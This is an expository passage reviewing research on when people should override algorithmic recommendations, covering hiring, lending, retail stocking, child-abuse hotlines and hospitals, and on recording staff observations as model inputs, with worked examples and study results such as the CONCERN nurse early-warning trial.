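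McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea in an online hiring game with 1,083 participants. They first released the study in January 2024, and the figures here are from a 2026 revision. Each participant made 25 hiring decisions. She knew which job an applicant wanted but not his personality type, while the algorithm used his personality type but not the job. Either fact alone would allow at most 76% correct decisions. The results they report imply the following pool, in which each personality type had two applicants for engineering, two for sales and one for communications:

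| Type | Engineering | Sales | Communications | Ordinary recommendation | Redesigned recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Bad | Bad | Don't hire | Don't hire |
| B | Good | Good | Bad | Hire | Hire |
| C | Good | Good | Bad | Hire | Hire |
| D | Good | Good | Good | Hire | Hire |
| E | Good | Bad | Good | Hire | Don't hire |

The two algorithms differ only on type E. Three of the five type E applicants are good, so the ordinary algorithm recommends hiring applicants of that type. But two of those three are engineers, and participants could see from a chart that every engineer was good, so they didn't need advice about them. Of the other three type E applicants, two are bad, so the redesigned algorithm recommends against hiring applicants of that type. It relies on participants to override it for the engineers.

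If participants had always followed the redesigned algorithm, they would have made 72% of decisions correctly, compared with 76% for the ordinary algorithm. But participants who could override the recommendations did better with the redesigned algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess also tested versions of both algorithms that gave no recommendation for types B and C, where a participant who knew the job could make the right decision without help.

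| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Ordinary | 76.2% |
| Ordinary, but none for B and C | 78.8% |
| Redesigned | 81.6% |
| Redesigned, but none for B and C | 80.1% |

With any of the last three sets of recommendations, participants did significantly better than people alone or the best algorithm alone. With the ordinary recommendations, they only matched the best algorithm. The difference between the last two sets could easily be due to chance. A rational participant would have done best with the final set, making one mistake in 25 decisions. Real participants made more mistakes when they had to decide for themselves, partly because they tended to hire applicants in proportion to their chance of being good. If 60% of sales applicants are good, someone with no other information should hire all of them rather than 60% of them.

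The algorithm with the highest score made a recommendation for every applicant. The redesign changed what it recommended, which resembles Amin and colleagues' proposal to train AI to predict what people miss. McDowell (2025), in *Designing AI That Keeps Human Decision-Makers in Mind*, an article for Stanford's business school, mistakenly attributes the best result to an algorithm that made recommendations selectively.

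### Finding out where people need advice

In the hiring game, the researchers knew each applicant's personality type, job and true ability, so they knew exactly what private information participants had. A court or hospital would have to work out from past decisions where people need advice. McLaughlin and Spiess propose a rule for this called "learning from mistakes". For each kind of record, the designer looks at the decisions people made without advice. The algorithm recommends hiring if reversing their rejections would have improved the results on average, recommends against hiring if reversing their acceptances would have done so, and otherwise recommends nothing.

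This rule does not always produce the recommendations that worked best in the game. Among the type E applicants whom participants rejected without advice, 53% were good, so the basic rule would recommend hiring type E. The redesigned algorithm recommended against hiring them because its design assumed that people would ignore bad advice about engineers.

McLaughlin and Spiess let the designer build such an assumption into the rule. Given the mistakes participants made in the game, the recommendation for type E changes to "don't hire" only if people are more than about four times as likely to take advice when they would otherwise be wrong as when they would otherwise be right. A designer can't determine whether that is true from data on unassisted decisions.

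The rule also requires outcomes for people whom managers rejected, which brings back the selective labels problem. An organization could instead randomly assign several sets of recommendations and keep whichever led to the best results for each kind of record. It would then have to assume that people respond to a recommendation the same way whatever the algorithm recommends in other cases. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* addresses the related problem of designing recommendations that people will follow only some of the time.

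Redesigned recommendations work only if people override them in the right cases. In the hiring game, the redesigned algorithm was worse than the ordinary one for anyone who always followed the recommendations. The experiment mostly avoided this risk. McLaughlin and Spiess excluded the roughly 35% of people who couldn't answer basic questions about the game. Of the 961 participants who then received recommendations, 376 answered at least one question about their own algorithm incorrectly, and the results were stronger among those who answered them all correctly. A judge who follows recommendations to avoid blame, as some judges in Kentucky may have done, could make worse decisions with an algorithm designed for people who sometimes override it.

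### From online tasks to courts and hospitals

Three changes clearly improved accuracy in these experiments: telling people which facts the algorithm used, teaching them to adjust only for what they alone knew, and redesigning the recommendations around their likely responses. The evidence for the first is mixed, because Holstein and colleagues' reminders changed how people made predictions but did not make the predictions more accurate. Recruiters worked harder with a weaker AI, but there is little evidence that this led to better decisions, and none that it was better than following the stronger AI.

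The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment made similar mistakes, so judges and other physicians may plausibly combine information badly too. It is less certain that the same remedies would help them, because the remedies that worked were tested only in simplified tasks.

In the hiring game, the private fact was a single word on the screen, and a chart showed exactly what it meant. A physician, by contrast, has to notice that her patient looks gray and decide what that implies, often while treating several other people. Her experience may help her do this better than an online participant, or it may have taught her a mistaken rule that nobody has corrected. The game also paid participants only for correct decisions, while a judge may have other aims or worry about blame. And it included nothing like the shocking crimes that made some bail judges release fewer people over their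 next few shifts.

Telling people which inputs a model uses would be the easiest of the three remedies to test in a workplace. A child-abuse hotline could randomly show some screeners a list of the score's inputs beside the score, and researchers could use hospital records to see whether the children in those cases came to less harm. Teaching screeners to adjust the score only for private information would be harder, because they would first need some evidence of how much a caller's hesitation or an untreated burn should change their estimate of the risk.

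## Who should be allowed to override, and when

In most of the experiments on combining evidence, people could depart from the model as often and as far as they liked. An employer or agency can also limit overrides. It might let a hiring manager choose only a few applicants with low test scores, or let call screeners override only some kinds of scores.

### A budget for departing from the test

In *Selecting Applicants*, Frankel (2021) works out how much freedom a firm should give a hiring manager. The firm has a fixed number of jobs and a test score for every applicant. As in Hoffman and colleagues' model, the manager has private information about the applicants' quality but also tastes that are worth nothing to the firm. The firm can't observe either, and it doesn't pay her based on how her hires turn out. It can only restrict which groups of applicants she may hire.

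Frankel considers two ways a firm can restrict a hiring manager. It can fix how many people she hires from each band of test scores, or it can set a minimum average score for her hires. Suppose 12 applicants with scores of 95, 90, 85 and so on down to 40 compete for four jobs. Under the first rule, she must hire three of the top four scorers, one of the middle four and none of the bottom four. Under the second, her hires' scores must average at least 80.

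| Scores of the people she hires | Average | Allowed by the band rule | Allowed by the minimum average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95, 90, 85, 70 | 85 | Yes | Yes |
| 95, 90, 75, 70 | 82.5 | No | Yes |
| 95, 90, 85, 50 | 80 | No | Yes |
| 95, 90, 70, 50 | 76.25 | No | No |

The minimum average limits how many points she can give up by overriding the test. The top four scores add up to 350 and her hires' scores must add up to at least 320, so she can give up 30 points. She can use all 30 on one applicant who tested badly but impressed her greatly, or divide them between two smaller exceptions.

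She will spend them where her preferences are strongest, and those preferences mix information with taste. If quality, scores, impressions and tastes all follow bell curves, the firm should discount her enthusiasm. Among applicants with the same score, someone she values one unit more is better for the firm by only

β = η / (η + σ_B²)

units on average. Here η is the variance in her estimates of quality that comes from her private information, and σ_B² is the variance in her tastes. A groundless impression counts as a taste, so noise lowers β as well. The less she knows or the stronger her tastes, the higher the minimum average should be, until the firm is hiring by test score alone.

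Frankel's 2019 manuscript gives a numerical example in which β is 0.26 and the firm hires a third of its applicants. The people hired are better than the average applicant by 0.488 standard deviations if the test decides, 0.486 if the manager has full discretion, and 0.591 under the best limit on the manager's discretion. A firm that compared only the first two options would see almost no difference and miss a gain of about 21%. Frankel chose these numbers partly to make limited discretion look considerably better, so other firms might gain less.

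The rules also work less well in small groups. When the manager hires four people out of 12, the best band rule captures 59% of the possible improvement over the test alone, and a minimum average that adjusts to the group's scores captures 72%. With 32 hires out of 96, the figures are 85% and 96%.

Fixing the number of hires at each test score removes the effect of some biases but not others. Suppose a manager cares twice as much about social skills as the firm does. If the interview tells her only about social skills and she has no other tastes, she still ranks applicants with the same test score just as the firm would, so the rule removes the effect of her bias completely. It can't do this for a manager who likes fellow rowers, because her taste changes the ranking among applicants with the same score.

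A firm may not know whether a manager who wants many exceptions is well informed or biased. Frankel shows that, under some further conditions, a minimum average test score is still the best rule. Managers with a lot of information or strong tastes will go right down to the minimum, while those with little information and weak tastes will stay above it. The firm then has to leave the second group alone, even though their choice reveals that they know little. If managers expected the firm to use that choice as a reason to push them even closer to the test, they would choose differently in the first place.

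The model assumes that the manager learns about applicants without effort and understands what she learns. It also assumes that all the applicants arrive at once. Screeners at a child-abuse hotline have to decide about each call soon after it comes in, so a screener with a limited number of overrides would have to use them without knowing what later callers will say.

### Caps, reasons and approvals

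Simpler limits are easier to run, but whether they help depends on which overrides they stop. In the worked example with a 20% score and a cue, each well-founded override prevented 0.3 errors on average, and each groundless one added 0.7. At those rates, a screener who made 100 well-founded overrides and 60 groundless ones would prevent 30 errors and add 42 on average, for a net increase of 12.

| Limit | Well-founded overrides | Groundless overrides | Change in errors |
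|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | +12 |
| Cap of 100, and she gives up the groundless ones | 100 | 0 | −30 |
| Cap of 100, and she can't tell them apart | 62.5 | 37.5 | +7.5 |
| Supervisor approves 90% of the well-founded and 50% of the groundless | 90 | 30 | −6 |
| Supervisor approves 90% of both | 90 | 54 | +10.8 |

A cap on overrides turns the loss into a gain only if the screener knows which of her overrides are weakest. Otherwise it makes the loss smaller, and it would shrink a gain in the same way. Unlike Frankel's minimum average, a cap also counts a small departure from the score the same as a large one. And a screener who used her last override on Tuesday couldn't override the score on Wednesday for the boy with the burned palm.

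Writing down a reason takes the screener some effort, which may discourage her from overriding on a whim. A written reason can also expose some mistakes, though it can't prove that she was right. If she writes that she raised her estimate because of the parent's earlier reports, and the score already includes them, a supervisor or even the software can point out that she has counted them twice. Someone can also check a statement that the father is in jail. "The caller sounded evasive" is much harder to check, though it may be just as informative, so a strict demand for reasons favors facts that are easy to put into words.

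Requiring reasons only for overrides also makes agreement the easier choice. This could be a mistake, judging by a field experiment with loan officers that the information systems researcher Tian Lu discusses in an interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026). The officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. An agency could ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where staff agreed with the score, too.

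Allegheny County requires a supervisor's approval before staff can close a high-risk report. This adds a second judgment, but the supervisor didn't hear the call. She has only the file, which the score already reflects, and what the screener tells her, so she can catch a misreading of the records more easily than she can judge a hesitation on the phone. If closing a report requires approval but investigating it doesn't, the county will also investigate more families, which makes sense only if a missed case is worse than a needless visit.

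### Override rights for people with a good record

Angelova and colleagues estimated that 10% of bail judges beat the algorithm. Letting only those judges override it would require identifying them, which is much harder than estimating how many there are.

The first difficulty is that each person makes few overrides. If one screener's overrides are right 55% of the time and another's are right 45% of the time, there is about a one in five chance that the worse screener's record will look at least as good after 40 overrides each. After 400 each, the chance is well under 1%, but reaching 400 could take many years. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' data averaged about 110 overrides in three and a half years.

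Choosing the best record from a large group makes matters worse. If 60 people were all right exactly half the time, the luckiest would still be right in about 68% of 40 overrides. Statisticians deal with this by pulling each person's record toward the group's average:

estimated skill = average + w × (record − average)

where w is the variance in true skill divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to chance. If true skill has a standard deviation of five percentage points around an average of 50%, then w is about 0.29 after 40 overrides, and a record of 68% suggests a true rate of only 55%. An agency that ignored this would hand out override rights largely by luck.

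Selective labels also leave gaps in each judge's record. If the court graded a judge only on visible mistakes, she could protect her record by jailing more people. Methods that estimate the missing outcomes give only noisy results for any one judge. Someone who loses override rights also stops building the record that might have justified restoring them.

In Frankel's model, a firm could set a manager's limit using only the average test score and average quality of her past hires. A manager whose hires turned out better should generally get more freedom. But Frankel notes that a manager who knows the firm is watching may change whom she hires, and that it can take a long time to learn how her hires performed. He suggests instead pooling the results of many managers, for example by trying different minimum average test scores and keeping the one that leads to the best hires.

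Pooling overrides across screeners also makes it possible to grant override rights by type of case. Forty overrides are too few to learn much about one screener, but 50 screeners with 40 each provide 2,000, which may be enough to learn whether overrides help when, for example, the family has no records.

### Two experiments in firms

Kesavan and Kushwaha (*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, 2020) tested the value of override rights at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's merchants could override a data-driven tool's stocking decisions in one group but not in the other. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average.

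The average combines very different results for different products. The merchants did better than the tool with products whose sales were growing, and worse with mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that the tool has little sales history to learn from for a new part, while a merchant may know which cars will soon need it. For an old part, the sales history already contains most of what she knows. A firm with similar results could let merchants override the tool only for growing products, though it should first check that the pattern holds for a new set of products.

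In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) made it easier for some lenders to override a machine-learning model's credit recommendations. The 428 lenders in the study were suppliers that let business customers pay later. The model, a credit-scoring company's neural network, recommended how much credit to give each customer. On November 30, 2018, a random half of the lenders got a slider to raise or lower the recommended amount, with instructions to use their expertise and private information. The data run from October 2018 to February 2019 and cover nearly 500,000 borrowers. The figures here come from the October 2019 manuscript; Costello and colleagues published a revised version in 2020.

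Lenders without the slider already had varying freedom to depart from the model. Some had to follow it strictly, and others needed a senior manager's approval. The slider helped because it changed the amount on the credit report itself, which many lenders needed to get a loan approved. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, and has no group in which the model decided alone.

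Departures from the recommendation grew 18% more among lenders with the slider than among the others, but total lending didn't change noticeably. The lenders made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, which suggests they mostly used what they knew to find customers the model had underrated. Late payments then fell 13% more than in the control group, and fewer loans went to collection agencies.

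The improvement was almost entirely among private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had the least information. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones that used social media. It made repayment worse where several lenders competed for the same customer. But sales orders rose 68% more among lenders with the slider, so some lenders may have knowingly accepted a greater risk of late payment to win business. Winning business would then be an omitted objective, since the model predicted only payment. The increase in orders is surprisingly large for such a short period, and the data don't show which customers placed them.

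Costello and colleagues also looked for signs that the adjustments reflected private information. Lenders were more likely to have written comments about the customers whose credit departed furthest from the model. Different lenders also adjusted the same customer's credit by very different amounts, which the researchers take as evidence that the lenders weren't all reacting to the same public facts. Noise would produce the same disagreement, so the better repayment is more convincing evidence. But the repayment evidence covers only two months, and the researchers did not register their subgroups in advance. Costello also served on the scoring company's advisory board.

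In both experiments, discretion helped where the model had little data. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to be a good basis for allowing overrides. In a randomized experiment in auto lending, *Rise of the Machines* found that loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits than loans approved by people and had 6.8% lower default rates. People matched the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but did worse on riskier, more complex ones. The experiment didn't test overrides of an algorithm's score, but it suggests that not every hard case should go to a person.

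### Reasons for discretion besides accuracy

An agency might give people broad discretion even if their overrides slightly reduced accuracy, partly to keep decisions accountable. A parent who loses a child to foster care can ask a caseworker to explain the decision and can challenge her explanation in court. If the caseworker had to follow a score, she could only say that she had no choice, and the people who made the choice by setting the cutoff would be harder to reach. Accountability is even weaker when staff are allowed to override the score but are afraid to, because they take the blame for decisions that the score effectively determined.

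The law may also require a human to consider the individual. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Under two of the exceptions, consent and contract, they can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing but not to treat it as decisive, and required them to explain what else supported the sentence.

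Neither rule depends on whether the person predicts better than the model. Both are hard to reconcile with a cap on overrides, because someone whose case comes up after the cap is reached gets no real consideration. They are easier to reconcile with a requirement to give reasons or get a supervisor's approval, as long as the person who reviews the case has the power to change the result.

Overrides can also limit the damage when a model fails. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) mentions pricing algorithms that offered a textbook for $23 million and thousands of other products for a penny, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000. A person checking the prices would have noticed these errors. Slower changes are harder to see. A model trained before a new drug, a new law or a factory closure will keep applying the old pattern, but the people who meet patients or defendants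 may notice the change months before anyone retrains the model.

Tests of overrides in normal times miss most of this benefit. Suppose discretion adds 12 errors per 1,000 cases when the model works, as in the table above, but prevents 200 per 1,000 when the model fails. Discretion would reduce errors overall if the model failed more than about 6% of the time. A well-monitored model may not fail that often.

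An organization can also get some of this protection by limiting overrides to emergencies. A retailer can let staff block a price of one penny without letting them reprice everything else, and a county can let a supervisor switch off a faulty score. These powers help less against slow changes, which people notice only if they still examine individual cases. They also require staff who can decide without the model. According to the slides *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, let an AI make all its loan decisions from 2021 until mid-2023, then gave the final decision back to loan officers. Officers who made no loan decisions in those years would have had little chance to stay in practice.

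## Recording private information as a model input

Under rules about overrides, a person still decides how much her private information should count. An agency could instead ask her to record what she noticed and use the model to estimate how much it matters. When the teacher calls about the boy with the burned palm, the screener would tick one box for an untreated injury and another for a child left alone, and the software would use both in the score. Each tick is an elicited input, a human observation recorded in a fixed form that the model uses like any other variable.

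The worked example with a 20% score and a cue shows why recording private information as a model input can be better than letting the person decide. On its own, the model acts on nobody and makes 200 errors per 1,000 people. A person who acts on the 100 people with the cue, and on 60 others for no good reason, makes 212. If she instead ticks a box for the same 160 people and leaves the decision to the model, errors stay at 200, because only 46% of people with a tick had the outcome in past cases, which is below the model's 50% threshold for acting. If she learns to tick the box only when she sees the cue, the rate among ticked cases rises to 65%, so the model acts on them and errors fall to 170.

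The same poor judgment therefore does harm when she uses it to override the model, but not when the model takes it as an input. This holds only if the model has enough past cases to learn what a tick means and she keeps using the box the way she did in those cases.

### Measuring and combining

The American psychologist Jack Sawyer separated the two jobs in a 1966 review. Earlier comparisons of clinicians with formulas had often confused how someone collects information with how someone combines it. Applied to a child-abuse hotline, his distinction gives four arrangements:

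| Information | A person combines it | A formula combines it |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | The screener reads the file and decides | The risk score decides |
| Records and what the screener heard | The screener decides, with or without a score | The score includes her recorded observations |

Sawyer reviewed 45 studies and concluded that formulas combined information better than clinicians did, however the information was collected. He thought clinicians could contribute most by putting their observations into an objective form for a formula to combine.

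Hillel Einhorn tested this idea in *Expert measurement and mechanical combination* (1972). Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, all of whom had since died. They rated several features of the tissue and then the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients had lived, but a formula that combined the ratings of separate features did predict survival. The formula had no other information, so the doctors had seen useful information but combined it badly. However, Einhorn asked the doctors to rate severity, which is not quite the same as forecasting survival.

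Recording a judgment doesn't make it informative. In Cowgill's experiment, ratings by screeners who had read the same résumés as the algorithm added nothing to its ranking. Einhorn's formula, by contrast, depended entirely on what the doctors saw.

### Asking for an adjustment instead of a forecast

A form can also ask for a number, and then the wording of the question matters. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) compares two questions. The usual one asks for a direct forecast, which is the person's own prediction. The alternative asks for a "private information adjustment", which is how far the algorithm's forecast should move to account for information that the person has and the algorithm doesn't use. The algorithm takes the answer to either question as an input.

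For the red backpack, the shop manager would answer 160 to the first question and 40 to the second. Her forecast is 60 above the algorithm's because the teacher's news adds 40 and her optimistic reading of the sales records adds 20. If she is always too optimistic by 20, the algorithm can learn to subtract 20, and her two answers are equally useful. But if she is too optimistic one month and too pessimistic the next, the algorithm can't separate the news from her misreading of the records.

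Suppose her private information should typically move the forecast up or down by 20 backpacks, and she typically misreads the records by 20 and misjudges the private information by 10. "Typically" here means a standard deviation, and the three amounts are unrelated. The table leaves out variation that nobody could have predicted.

| What the algorithm gets from her | Weight it should learn | Typical error that remains |
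|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 20.0 |
| Her own forecast | 44% of its difference from the algorithm's | 14.9 |
| Her adjustment | 80% of the adjustment | 8.9 |

Her adjustment is the better input because it leaves out her misreading of the records, which the algorithm reads better than she does. If she read them perfectly, the error would be 8.9 with either question. If she typically misjudged the private information by 40 instead of 10, the errors would be nearly equal, at 18.3 and 17.9, because neither answer would contain much useful information.

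Ibrahim and colleagues prove this pattern in a simplified model. The adjustment's advantage comes from people's random errors, so it disappears for a perfectly consistent forecaster. The advantage grows with random error in using the public data and shrinks with random error in using the private information. Their experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested a different remedy, in which people changed the algorithm's forecast themselves. Under that remedy, the manager would add her full 40 to the forecast, whereas the algorithm here would add only 32 because her past adjustments were somewhat unreliable. Both methods require her to know which facts the algorithm already uses. For example, the Allegheny screener who thought the score ignored allegations would have included them in her adjustment.

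In *Predicting Re-Employment* (2023), Gerard van den Berg and colleagues compared three forecasts of whether newly unemployed people in Germany would find work within six months. The jobseekers estimated their own chances, their caseworkers said whether they expected them to succeed, and a machine-learning model made a prediction from administrative records. The jobseekers' forecasts, and to a lesser extent the caseworkers', sometimes contained information that the model lacked. For example, a jobseeker may know that a former colleague has promised her a job in March. She would find it hard to say how much that should change the prediction of a model she has never seen, so an employment office might do better to ask whether she has an offer.

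### Groups of cases that no model can tell apart

An elicited input improves a model only if it separates cases that the model would otherwise treat alike. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, developed a way to find such cases, based on what they call algorithmic indistinguishability. An organization first chooses a class of models that it could realistically use, such as all small decision trees. A group of cases is indistinguishable if, within the group,

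|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α for every model f in the class

Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small tolerance. In other words, none of the models can predict who in the group will have the outcome. The method then has three steps:

1. Sort all past cases into indistinguishable groups.
2. Within each group, check whether the human's judgments predicted the outcome.
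3. For a new case, find its group and give the human's judgment the weight it earned there, which may be zero.

Alur and colleagues prove that, within each group, this lowers the expected squared error by at least 4 × Cov(Y, D)² − 2α compared with any model in the class, where D is the human's judgment. Suppose half of a group of 100 patients have a disease and no model can tell which half. A physician flags 50 patients, and 35 of them have it. Forecasting 50% for everyone gives a squared error of 0.25. Forecasting 70% for the patients she flagged and 30% for the others gives 0.21, a reduction of 0.04. The covariance is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the covariance term in the formula gives the same reduction, 4 × 0.10² = 0.04.

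The researchers tested the method on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading models from a public competition. The majority view of five radiologists served as the correct answer, and three other radiologists each read the X-rays individually. Overall, these three detected atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, about as well as the models. But for 148 of the 500 patients, all eight models predicted atelectasis. Based on the reported percentages, the models were right about 106 of these patients and wrong about 42, and the error counts below use these figures.

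| Who reads the 148 X-rays | Collapsed lungs identified | Other patients correctly cleared | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 100% | 0% | 42 |
| Radiologist 1 | 84.0% | 42.9% | 41 |
| Radiologist 2 | 72.6% | 47.6% | 51 |
| Radiologist 3 | 93.4% | 19.0% | 41 |

The radiologists could tell apart some patients whom the models could not, but letting them decide these cases would hardly have reduced the number of errors. Their readings are more useful as a model input. Among the 148 patients, 72% had a collapsed lung. The share was 79% among those radiologist 1 called positive and 49% among those radiologist 1 called negative. That difference might change a decision about an expensive follow-up scan, but not a decision to treat everyone whose risk is above 40%, because both groups are above that threshold.

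The radiologists in the X-ray study saw only the image, as the models did, so that result is also not evidence of private information. Alur and colleagues regard it as a lower bound on what radiologists could add. Physicians who had also examined the patient might add more, although the written history helped radiologists only a little in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

A second test in the same study comes closer to testing the role of private information. People looked at photographs of groups that had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The model used 33 features from each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. It was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human participants. Among groups that the model couldn't tell apart, human guesses still predicted success, perhaps because people noticed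 expressions or postures that weren't among the 33 features.

Alur and colleagues tested the method on emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. They report that using physicians' admission decisions as an input lowered the squared error from 0.144 to 0.136 in a test set of 724 patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians admitted nearly everyone, so the admission decision is a crude input. A rating of how worried the physician was might have contained more information.

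The researchers also considered letting physicians decide only for the group of patients where their judgment had been most informative, and having the algorithm decide the other 86% of cases. Compared with the physicians' actual decisions, this rule would have avoided roughly 100 unnecessary admissions among the 724 patients, but sent home about seven more patients who had an adverse outcome. It would have admitted 97.4% of patients with adverse outcomes, below the guideline minimum of 99%. The researchers compared 2,187 rules on these same patients, so the one they highlight would probably do somewhat worse with new patients.

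### Nurses' charting as an early warning

A hospital nurse may notice that a patient is slightly pale or confused before his vital signs change. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund et al., 2021) reports that nurses often record such concerns in the electronic chart, but other staff rarely look at these comments. The paper's system, CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs), uses this charting behavior as a model input, so nurses don't have to fill in another form.

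A worried nurse checks a patient more often than hospital rules require and writes more about him. The model uses patterns such as the frequency and timing of her entries to predict whether the patient will deteriorate within 24 hours. It updates this prediction every hour and shows it to the care team as a green, yellow or red icon. The developers built the model with data from 217,166 hospital stays between 2015 and 2019.

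Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested the system in 74 units at four hospitals in the northeastern United States. In half of the units, chosen at random, staff saw the icons. One hospital system ran the trial from October 2020 to October 2021, and the other from October 2021 to October 2022. The analysis covers 60,893 hospital stays. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

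At any given time in their stay, patients in units with the icons were 36% less likely to die (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). NEJM Journal Watch reports mortality of 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Patients with the system also had a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis and a 25% higher risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Their stays were about 9% shorter by the preprint's own estimate, though its headline figure is 11.2%. The system made no significant difference to cardiac arrests or readmissions.

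Deaths fell by more than a third, a surprisingly large effect for a colored icon, and part of the drop may come from how the researchers counted. The analysis included only each patient's first serious event, so it missed deaths that followed a transfer to intensive care. Because the system increased these transfers, it could have moved some deaths out of the count. But this is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since nearly all of the additional transferred patients would have had to die. Patients also moved between units with and without the icons, which makes the comparison less reliable.

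The trial is good evidence that the system helped patients, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from what nurses knew. The other units saw no CONCERN score, so an hourly warning visible to the whole team might have produced some of the benefit even if it had used only vital signs. To measure the contribution of the nurses' knowledge, researchers would need to give some units the same icon with a score that left out the nurses' charting.

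Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, compared such models on past records of 63,285 intensive-care admissions at US hospitals. The patient died or had a cardiac arrest in 5.4% of these admissions. The models made their predictions 12 hours before that event or, if there was none, 12 hours before the patient went home.

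| Inputs | Deteriorating patients identified | Warnings that were correct | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and level of consciousness | 24% | 12% | 0.67 |
| Frequency of nurses' charting | 23% | 19% | 0.67 |
| Both | 28% | 26% | 0.71 |

Charting frequency alone did about as well as the clinical signs, and the two together did better than either. But some of the combined model's advantage may come from weighting the vital signs better rather than from charting, because the researchers fitted its weights to their data, while the clinical model was a standard point system with a fixed cutoff. Charting frequency also reflects more than a nurse's concern. She may take a patient's blood pressure every 15 minutes because a physician ordered it, or because the monitor shows that it is falling.

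### Turning notes and speech into inputs

Just as CONCERN uses what nurses already do, a language model can use what people already write or say. For example, it can read a screener's account of a call and fill in the boxes for an untreated injury and a child left alone. Alur and colleagues' theorem extends to free text if a suitable model first turns the text into a prediction.

The main advantage of text over a new form is that text already exists for past cases. A county that adds a box to its form today has no past cases from which to learn what a tick predicts. But if it has kept written accounts of calls for ten years, a language model can fill in the box for all of them in a few days. The county could then test whether the new variable predicts anything before asking screeners to record it.

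Aka and colleagues' hiring experiments suggest that the output of such a system can be useful to people. Applicants were more likely to pass a later interview if recruiters had shortlisted them using an AI's interview report. But the recruiters combined the inputs themselves, so the experiments don't show what a model would have gained from those inputs.

Small errors in reading the text can make an input useless. In the worked example, suppose a language model detects the cue in 90 of the 100 people who have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of the other 900. It flags 135 people, of whom about 65 (48%) will have the outcome. That is just below the threshold for acting, so the tool changes no decisions even though it seems quite accurate. People who tick boxes carelessly cause the same problem.

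A language model can also extract more than the county intended. If the screener writes "recommend investigation" at the end of her account, the text contains her decision as well as her observations. A model trained on it may learn to copy her judgments, including the groundless ones. And the model can't recover what she never wrote down, such as a long pause before the caller answered.

### Where recorded inputs fail

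A form cannot include a field for every fact that might matter. The broken leg in Meehl's example is too rare for anyone to have anticipated it. The form can instead ask the screener how far to adjust the score, and her answer can reflect any fact. But the model gives every adjustment the same learned weight. If a clerk has merged two families' files, the screener should discard the score completely, but a model that gives her adjustment 80% weight would keep a fifth of the error.

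A fact may be too rare for a model to learn from even if the form has a box for it. Suppose callers describe an untreated injury in 1% of calls. After 5,000 calls, the county has 50 examples. If 15 of those children enter foster care, their true rate of entry could plausibly be from about 17% to 43%. The county also has to wait two years for the last outcomes, and selective labels make the rate even harder to estimate.

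The psychologist Robyn Dawes offered a partial solution in 1979 in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*. He presented evidence that a formula can outpredict clinical intuition even when it weights every variable equally. The county would then need to know only whether an injury raises or lowers the risk, though even that may be unclear for a caller's hesitation.

Recording also takes time. Twenty extra questions at ten seconds each would add more than three minutes to a call that already takes about half an hour, and tired screeners may start ticking boxes at random. CONCERN avoids this problem, but the meaning of its input could change if a hospital automated its charting or told nurses to chart less.

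People may also distort their answers to get the score they want. Suppose a county has trained its model on honest answers, so that a tick means a 65% risk. A screener who wants a family investigated for some other reason can tick the box even if she hasn't heard about an injury. If she does this for 60 people without the cue, the model acts on all of them, and the number of errors goes back to 212. She has in effect overridden the model, but the records show that everyone followed it. Retraining would lower the weight on the box, and the model would then underestimate the risk when a tick is honest.

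Allegheny County's system already makes shading possible, since screeners can add allegations and rerun the score. An agency can make shading harder by hiding the score until the screener has submitted her answers, and by preferring facts that someone can check. It can also look for screeners who tick a box far more often than colleagues who take similar calls.

Bias can enter the model in the same way. For example, screeners might assess 100 poor families and 100 others, with 15 unsafe homes in each group. Children from 40% of the unsafe homes and 10% of the other homes will later come to harm. The screeners tick "unsafe home" for all 30 unsafe homes and also for 15 poor families whose homes are only shabby. Among ticked families, the true risk is 25% for poor families and 40% for the others. A model given only the ticks predicts a 30% risk for both groups, which is too high for the poor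 families and too low for the others.

If the model's inputs also show which families are poor, it can learn to give their ticks less weight. But this works only if the outcome is free of the same bias. If investigators and courts also mistake a shabby home for an unsafe one, they will remove more of those children, and the data will seem to confirm the screeners' judgment. Still, an auditor can examine a recorded tick, whereas an override based on the same impression may leave no record of its cause.

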